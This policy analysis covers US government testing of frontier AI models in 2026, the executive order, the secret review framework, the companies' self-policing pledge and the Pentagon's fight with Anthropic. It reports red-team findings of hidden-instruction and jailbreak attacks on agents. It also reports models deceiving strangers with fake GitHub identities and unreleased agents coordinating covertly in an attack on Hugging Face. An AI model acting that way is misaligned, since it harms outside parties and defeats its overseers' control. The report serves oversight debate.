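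On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, as well as joint research. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that the tests cover cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security risks, but that officials do not block releases. Later that month the department removed the web page about the new agreements without explaining why.

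### What CAISI has found

CAISI's testers typically give a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into practice computer systems, and compare its score with those of other models. They also try to get around its safeguards. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

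In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to mislead the agent could have taken control of the systems it was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is probably the best example of voluntary testing working well. The company had good reason to want the flaws fixed, and fixing them was cheap. The example is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the only remedy were to hold back a profitable model for several months.

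In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission for the tests because anyone can download its models. Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which fits the center's new mission, but they are useful to any business choosing a model.

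### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave access only to selected organizations, so they could repair their own systems first. The size of the advance is disputed. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

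In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, an interview with Tews (2026), University of Texas law professor Kevin Frazier describes a "Mythos moment" in the White House, when officials realized that a public release of Anthropic's Mythos model could expose flaws that hospitals, power companies and the government had not yet patched. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed similar abilities, so the government could not address the problem through Anthropic alone. The law firm Arnold & Porter adds in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that more such models will follow and that some of their developers will not restrict access.

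Mythos gave administration officials who worried about frontier models a concrete, immediate reason to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the most important of these officials, although he does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon went to him with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, and that critical infrastructure operators trusted him.

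The change was uneven. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

### The May draft

By May the White House had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

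David Sacks, the former AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official. He relayed the worry that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow American companies down. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump too. Another source said Trump "just hates regulation".

Most of the draft dealt with the government's own computers, and only one section covered the voluntary review. The review could last up to 90 days, which is a long time in this industry. If a new model would add $2 billion to a company's yearly revenue, a 90-day delay would cost the company about $490 million in revenue, and a 30-day delay about $160 million. The cost would be lower if the company used the same weeks for its own tests and preparations.

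Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, noted that companies had recently released six models in about three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any one time if each review took 90 days, or two if each took 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, also doubted that CAISI had the resources for 90-day reviews.

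Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory. Bessent's group reportedly wanted the order signed.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The main change was a shorter review, cut from 90 days to 30. Politico called this the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sacks then defended the order, saying developers could now take part without delaying their releases. The order still had the features that could lead to licensing, so either the length of the review was his main objection or he had lost the argument about the rest.

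### Section 3 of the June order, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to design the program. They had to consult several White House officials and NIST.

**Classified benchmarks.** The agencies first develop secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold for which models the program covers. They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy helps prevent developers from training a model to do well or badly on the tests. But the threshold may also be secret, and most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers could spend months training a model without knowing whether the program covers it.

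After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The process normally starts when a developer asks about a model it is still working on. The order sets no deadline for an answer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and applies it. If the benchmark misses a dangerous skill, no outside expert could notice. The federation proposes that research centers already working for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The extra check would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

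**Access for up to 30 days.** The developer of a covered model can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", the outside organizations that get a model early, as some did with Mythos. Many news reports wrongly described this as 30 days before public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out.

For example, a company that plans to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September. If the public release followed in December and the developer let the government keep its access, the government would have had the model for about three months by then. But the order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage. The company could release the model to everyone on 2 October, and Just Security notes that the government and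 a developer could keep a model within a small circle indefinitely.

The wording could also force the British institute or an independent evaluator to wait until the government's 30 days were over, if it counts as a trusted partner. Frazier pointed out to Tews that the order does not specify whether these are calendar days or business days.

Developers and the government select the trusted partners together, to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to suitable tools, including covered models. But he did not define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one. Selection is commercially valuable because a security company with early access can protect its customers sooner than a rival without it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish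 criteria based on what an organization does. According to Just Security, one law firm has already advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances.

The section ends with the clause against mandatory licensing. Trump gave up very little by including it, because he had cited no statute that would support a licensing system, and courts would probably have blocked one without such support.

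A separate part of the order, meant to make use of the test results, called for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches.

### CAISI after the order

The White House order gives NIST a consulting role through the commerce secretary. It does not name CAISI, although CAISI had the civilian government's most experienced testers and working agreements with five developers.

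Later in June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources for this. CAISI had not resumed publication in November. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since then.

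By November the administration had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass a favored company. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and money, ABC News reported. Outsiders have no good way to tell which of these is happening while the center's reports remain unpublished.

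### The unpublished August framework

The agencies' 60-day deadline to finish the program was Saturday, 1 August, and on Monday a White House official said the tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during security tests, and OpenAI had already reported the attack on Hugging Face.

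On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. The administration decided not to publish it. What the public knows comes mainly from people who attended or heard about the meeting, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

- The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
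- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. They should send a version that is nearly ready to launch, not an early one.
- Officials from several agencies run the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The company's own employees may have only limited access.

The government has resisted attempts to learn more about its framework for testing AI models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Nearly everything in them was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).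 The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have objected to the program's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer, who wants as few rules as possible, called the program a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than Biden's. The administration has reasons to keep test questions and newly found flaws secret, but those reasons do not obviously apply to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the criteria for trusted partners.

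Smaller labs also object that they have to guess at the framework's rules, because officials explained them to only a handful of companies. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework and are unsure whether they could volunteer. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion could also help these developers by sparing them a review that their larger rivals face. The net effect probably depends on whether large buyers, especially the federal government, start to ask for reviewed models.

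Excluding open models leaves a serious gap in safety oversight. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most worry the US government. A voluntary American program could hardly have tested those before release, but CAISI can download and test them afterward, as it did with DeepSeek.

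| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | August 2026 framework, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Those of companies that signed | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, misuse and other national security risks | Cyberattacks | National security risks, not clearly defined |
| Who decides or tests | CAISI | The NSA designates models | Officials from several agencies |
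| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Public results | Some until June 2026 | Not required | None planned, as far as is known |
| Power to block a release | No | No | None reported |

### If a developer declines

The order does not penalize a developer for declining to participate. The developer does not have to ask whether its model is above the threshold, and if it never asks, the NSA may not see the model until its public release. Declining can also save the developer up to 30 days.

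But companies that refuse may still face informal pressure. Arnold & Porter points out that the order does not specify consequences for refusing, which leaves agencies free to create incentives to take part, for instance in government purchasing. Frazier imagines a president publicly praising the companies that took part and naming those that did not. The government also has other powers over individual companies, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

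These pressures work best on companies that are large and visible, sell to the government, or need its goodwill. A startup with private customers and no federal contracts has much less to lose by declining to take part. The program may therefore be nearly compulsory for the developers that already do the most testing and optional for everyone else.

The leading companies also have incentives to join. Just Security argues that they gain influence over the rules, a say in who gets early access and some of the government's legitimacy. Their participation is therefore fairly reliable as long as the program suits them, but they could threaten to leave if the tests became demanding.

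### If a test finds danger

Suppose the NSA finds on day 20 of a review that a new model can break into the control systems of most American power companies. The order specifies no next step. Officials can warn the developer, report the flaws to the clearinghouse and ask the developer to delay the release. The developer can agree, add safeguards or release the model on schedule.

The remaining ten days would not be enough to fix the systems. Google's security research team, Project Zero, normally gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing its details, and many users install the repair much later. Releasing the model only to trusted partners for a few months would help, but this also depends on the developer.

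In practice, a company would be unlikely to ignore such a warning, because it would face lawsuits and public anger if something went wrong, and the government could look for legal authority to stop it. The harder cases are ambiguous ones, where a model is somewhat better at hacking than the last and the developer considers its safeguards sufficient. A licensing system would settle who decides whether to release the model. Under the June order, the developer decides unless someone in the White House intervenes.

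The first such decisions depended little on test results. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models shortly before the company took it offline, but Transformer reports that the testing had little influence on the outcome. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to persuade Trump. CAISI also had little involvement when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

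There is also little public evidence that the American tests make models safer. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out or the government classified. The British institute has no power to regulate companies either, so its record suggests that voluntary testing can produce useful results when testers have enough money and staff.

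### If the danger is not hacking

The order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. The reported wording of the August framework, "national security risks", might include biological weapons, but the tests officials announced measured hacking ability. For other dangers, the government still relies on CAISI's agreements and its $15 million in funding.

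Benchmarks of a model's abilities also do not measure how it tends to use them. In July 2026 the British institute gave two models internet access during cybersecurity tests, with some safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. Nolan reports that the researchers still did not fully understand why the models did this. Even a high hacking score, which would have shown that the models could do serious damage, would not have shown that they would deceive strangers.

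The framework leaves a further gap because it asks for a nearly finished model, which a company may already have used internally for months. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A federal review of the nearly finished version would probably have come too late to prevent this attack. Limiting employees' access during the review would reduce internal use for at most 30 days.

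### The case for voluntary testing

Defenders of the program point first to its speed. The White House had a finished framework 62 days after Trump signed the order, while Biden's reporting rule took more than ten months just to be proposed. Agencies can also change a voluntary test as soon as a new kind of model appears, whereas a threshold written into a rule can become outdated, as Biden's did. But mandatory measures can also be quick. Commerce sent out its compulsory survey 88 days after Biden's order because an existing statute allowed it.

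The second argument is that the NSA knows things that no company or civilian agency does. It tracks how foreign governments break into American networks, so it can judge whether a model would give those governments new capabilities. It can also test a model against secret government systems and warn the systems' operators about what it finds. Frazier calls the review a "kick the tires" period whose main purpose is to let the government prepare its own defenses, so on this view the program can succeed even if it never leads to changes in a model.

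Critics usually reply that CAISI could have led the work and brought in the NSA where it needed classified knowledge. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency", where people can see and question it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it helps fix software flaws but also uses them to spy on other countries. In 2017 hackers published a tool that the agency had built to exploit a flaw in Windows, and other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If the NSA learned of hundreds of new flaws from a frontier model, it might want to keep some of them secret for its own use.

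The best argument for voluntary testing is probably that the alternative is worse. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an order the government would still demand access to powerful models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. If a serious AI cyberattack then occurred, the White House would have to improvise under great pressure and would probably overreact. This is less likely if a modest process already exists, with trained staff and companies that know whom to call. The June order created some of that process, but the secrecy of the August framework removes part of the benefit, because companies that have not seen it still do not know what the government will ask of them.

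## The AI companies' pledge to police themselves

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a pledge under which the companies check their own safety measures. The pledge covers more of a model's life than the federal tests do, because it applies during training as well as after release, but federal officials take no part in the checks.

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

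Zuckerberg, who had reportedly phoned Trump before the White House called off its May order on testing, apparently wrote the first draft of the pledge. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that he began thinking about a pact at the previous week's state dinner for Xi Jinping. That timing may help explain why the text is so short and general.

### The four steps

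Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

1. Put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
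2. Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorization, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

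The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they would carry them out regardless (Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026)). This does not commit them to supporting a law. Amodei stressed that the pledge was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished", as Basu (2026) put it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

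Trump called the pledge "morally binding", which means it has no legal force. He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but under the pledge's text each company polices only itself. Four AI company heads had backed a coordinated slowdown 17 days earlier, but the signers did not promise to slow down or to hold back a model that fails an audit.

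### What an auditor would have to check

Testing a model shows what the model can do. An audit under the pledge would instead show whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". To check the promise about hacking, for example, an auditor could:

1. List every place where the company's models can run code or reach a network, including training, testing and employees' everyday use.
2. Examine the barriers around each one and find out who can switch them off.
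3. Read a sample of past logs to see whether monitoring software caught bad behavior and how quickly a person responded.
4. Stage an escape attempt without warning the staff on duty.
5. Look up earlier incidents and confirm that the company fixed their causes.

An auditor who reads a sample of logs can easily miss serious problems, because they are rare. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong and the auditor reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing a bad run is about 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 30,000. Another AI model could read all the logs, but the auditor would then need to know how often that model misses a problem.

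How often audits happen also matters, and the companies did not promise a particular schedule. An auditor who read OpenAI's logs in June might have found the notes that its agents had been leaving for one another since May, but one who visited every January would not have.

The words "as intended" are probably the biggest weakness, because each company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's policy is to have a person review 1% of the alarms its monitoring software raises. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if 1% is far too little. Alignment is even harder to audit, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

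### Who could do the audit

The companies did not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A firm might audit controls that it helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. The objection is sound, though Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

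She sees two kinds of candidates. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's management and evidence. Few organizations are good at both. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, has shown that outsiders can do the technical part. Its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

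Accountants are starting to work with technical testers. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests by AIUC. But auditing a business that uses an AI agent for customer service is much simpler than auditing a lab whose unreleased models write their own code and train their successors. A frontier lab's auditor would need access to those models and to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

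### What the pledge leaves open

The four steps closely resemble how large American companies check their financial reports, using internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. In finance, however, the law provides most of what the AI companies left out of their pledge.

Much of that law came after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen good reason to keep Enron happy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect the auditors. An executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

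AI auditors have no comparable standards to apply and no overseer to inspect their work. The companies wrote that the four steps would give the public confidence in their technology, but they did not promise to publish the auditors' findings. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the pledge.

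Existing law might fill a small part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception. A company that included the four steps in the safety plan it publishes under California's SB 53 could also face a penalty for ignoring them.

A board committee also needs independence. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who blocked a release against his wishes could lose their seats. In September 2024, well before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a board committee with the power to delay releases. On the day of the pledge, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed security concerns from their own staff months before the first break-ins. If the report is right, staff saw the problem but could not get it fixed, which the second and fourth steps are supposed to prevent.

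### Deadlines set in December

Trump's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, took over contact with the companies in October. It told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signers, and the White House published the first deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

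- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will hire them a month before the standards are due. Auditors usually need to watch a control operate for several months before concluding that it works. If the controls start on 1 February and the auditors watch them for three months, the first full reports could not arrive before May.

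The new controls are to monitor "critical areas", which nobody has publicly defined. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This arrangement is convenient for both sides, but an industry group is unlikely to tell officials that one of its members is falling short of its pledge.

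### The 2023 commitments to Biden

Companies had made similar promises before. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection signed voluntary commitments at Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All six companies in the 2026 pledge except xAI had signed these earlier commitments.

The companies promised to let internal and external testers attack their models before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks with each other and the government, and publish their models' abilities and limits (White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). They also promised to develop ways to label AI-generated images and sound. The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Fortune,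 2023), and neither does the new pledge, made three years later.

The most detailed study of how well companies kept these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. They scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

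A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company had poor security, since it may have had good reasons to keep the details private. The scores also do not show what the companies would have done without the commitments, as several had already been testing and documenting their models.

Companies could also interpret the promises loosely. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to millions of people in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only about three weeks later. The company explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental.

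The new pledge is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it makes a board committee responsible for fixing problems. But it omits the earlier promises to publish information and share it with the government. Biden's White House called the 2023 commitments an "important bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and companies knew an executive order was coming. Under Trump, they have much less reason to expect a binding rule if they fall short.

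### The electricity pledge

In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build, provide or buy the power their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades, so that households would not have to. Trump had said a week earlier that the deal would be "mandatory", but the government has no official way to enforce it, according to *What to know about Trump's AI deal* (Long and Behr, 2026).

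The White House has some leverage over the companies. A senior official told Long and Behr that they need many government approvals to build data centers, so he was "not worried about people going rogue". State regulators also decide how utilities divide their costs, and many states already have special rates for data centers. Regulators can measure whether customers are paying for data centers, though the accounting is complicated. Based on a 2025 spending plan, one analyst estimated that customers in seven eastern states would pay at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions that serve data centers.

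| | 2023 commitments | March 2026 electricity pledge | September 2026 pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signers | 7 companies, later 16 | 7 companies | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models before release and publish their abilities and limits | Pay for data centers' power and grid upgrades | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee |
| Who can check | Outside testers; the public, from company reports | Utilities and state regulators | An auditor the company hires |
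| Penalty in the text | None | None | None |
| Main outside pressure | The prospect of regulation | Government permits | Trump's task force and public opinion |

The electricity pledge should be easier to enforce than the September one. Officials can check a company's power bills against what it promised to pay, and a company that cheats will still need permits for its next project. But a developer needs no federal permit to train or release a model, and if its controls are weak, people outside the company may not find out until something goes wrong.

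Both 2026 pledges also partly describe what the companies were already doing. The White House official said the electricity pledge formalized existing practice. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) says the same about the September pledge. Such a promise can still be useful if it stops a company from quietly dropping a practice later.

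### Pauses and delays

AI companies have sometimes held back when no rule required it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI was pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make its AI more independent.

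Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

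In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. An effect that small is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors are still training models. But the delay could be worth more than those few days if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model safer.

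Some employees doubt that such measures are enough. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

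Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe, and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, supports that. The September pledge covers "training and deployment", but the signers did not specify whether internal use counts as deployment.

### Knowledge, speed and competition

The best argument for self-policing is that companies know their models far better than officials do and can act immediately. OpenAI could stop its September rollout without a hearing or a court order, while no federal agency had general authority to stop it. Trump also said that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. If he is right, though, the external auditors in his pledge will also struggle to do so.

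Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will use this knowledge well. Suppose two labs have similar new models, and each model needs six more weeks of safety work. A lab that releases early while its rival waits takes $200 million of business from the rival. Skipping the work adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs $50 billion, of which the lab would have to pay $5 billion. Its own expected cost is therefore $50 million. With these invented numbers, a lab can expect the following:

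| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab waits | $0 | Loses $200 million |
| Lab releases | Gains $150 million | Loses $50 million |

Each lab is $150 million better off releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and lose $50 million each, though neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Everyone else bears an expected cost of $900 million. A penalty of more than $150 million for skipping the work would make waiting the better choice, but the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation.

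Real companies sometimes wait even when their competitors don't, as Anthropic has, so the example leaves out some reasons for caution. A serious accident could ruin a company's reputation, and employees may quit if they think their employer is reckless. Trump relies on this pressure when he says that "their companies are at stake". But it is weakest for a company that is short of money or falling behind, which also has the most to gain from cutting corners.

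Waiting would put a company at less of a disadvantage if it could be sure that its rivals were waiting too. The auditors in the September pledge could help by confirming that a company had paused a training run or finished its safety work. This would require the companies to agree on when to pause and to let the auditors share their findings with competitors. They might also need the government's approval, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law.

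## Federal action against AI companies under existing powers

The September pledge has no penalties, but the federal government has other ways to pressure the companies that signed it. It can exclude a company from government contracts, restrict exports of its products, investigate its claims to consumers and prosecute crimes. Congress created most of these powers for other purposes. In 2026 the Trump administration used several of them against AI companies, most forcefully against Anthropic.

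### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The first dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

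On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026)). Both posted their announcements on social media, and neither cited a legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026)).

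On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a military procurement law, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. The Act defines this risk as the possibility that someone could sabotage a system, extract its data or otherwise manipulate it to interfere with how it works. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received notice on 4 March but did not get the determination until 19 March. By then the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

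Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop hostile countries and saboteurs, and that the government was punishing the company for disagreeing. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. That would have hurt the company far less, but it would not have stopped contractors from building Claude into systems they supply to the Pentagon.

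In court, the Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's announcement. It said the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor that had taken the announcement literally would have dropped Claude entirely without being legally required to.

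### The conflicting court rulings

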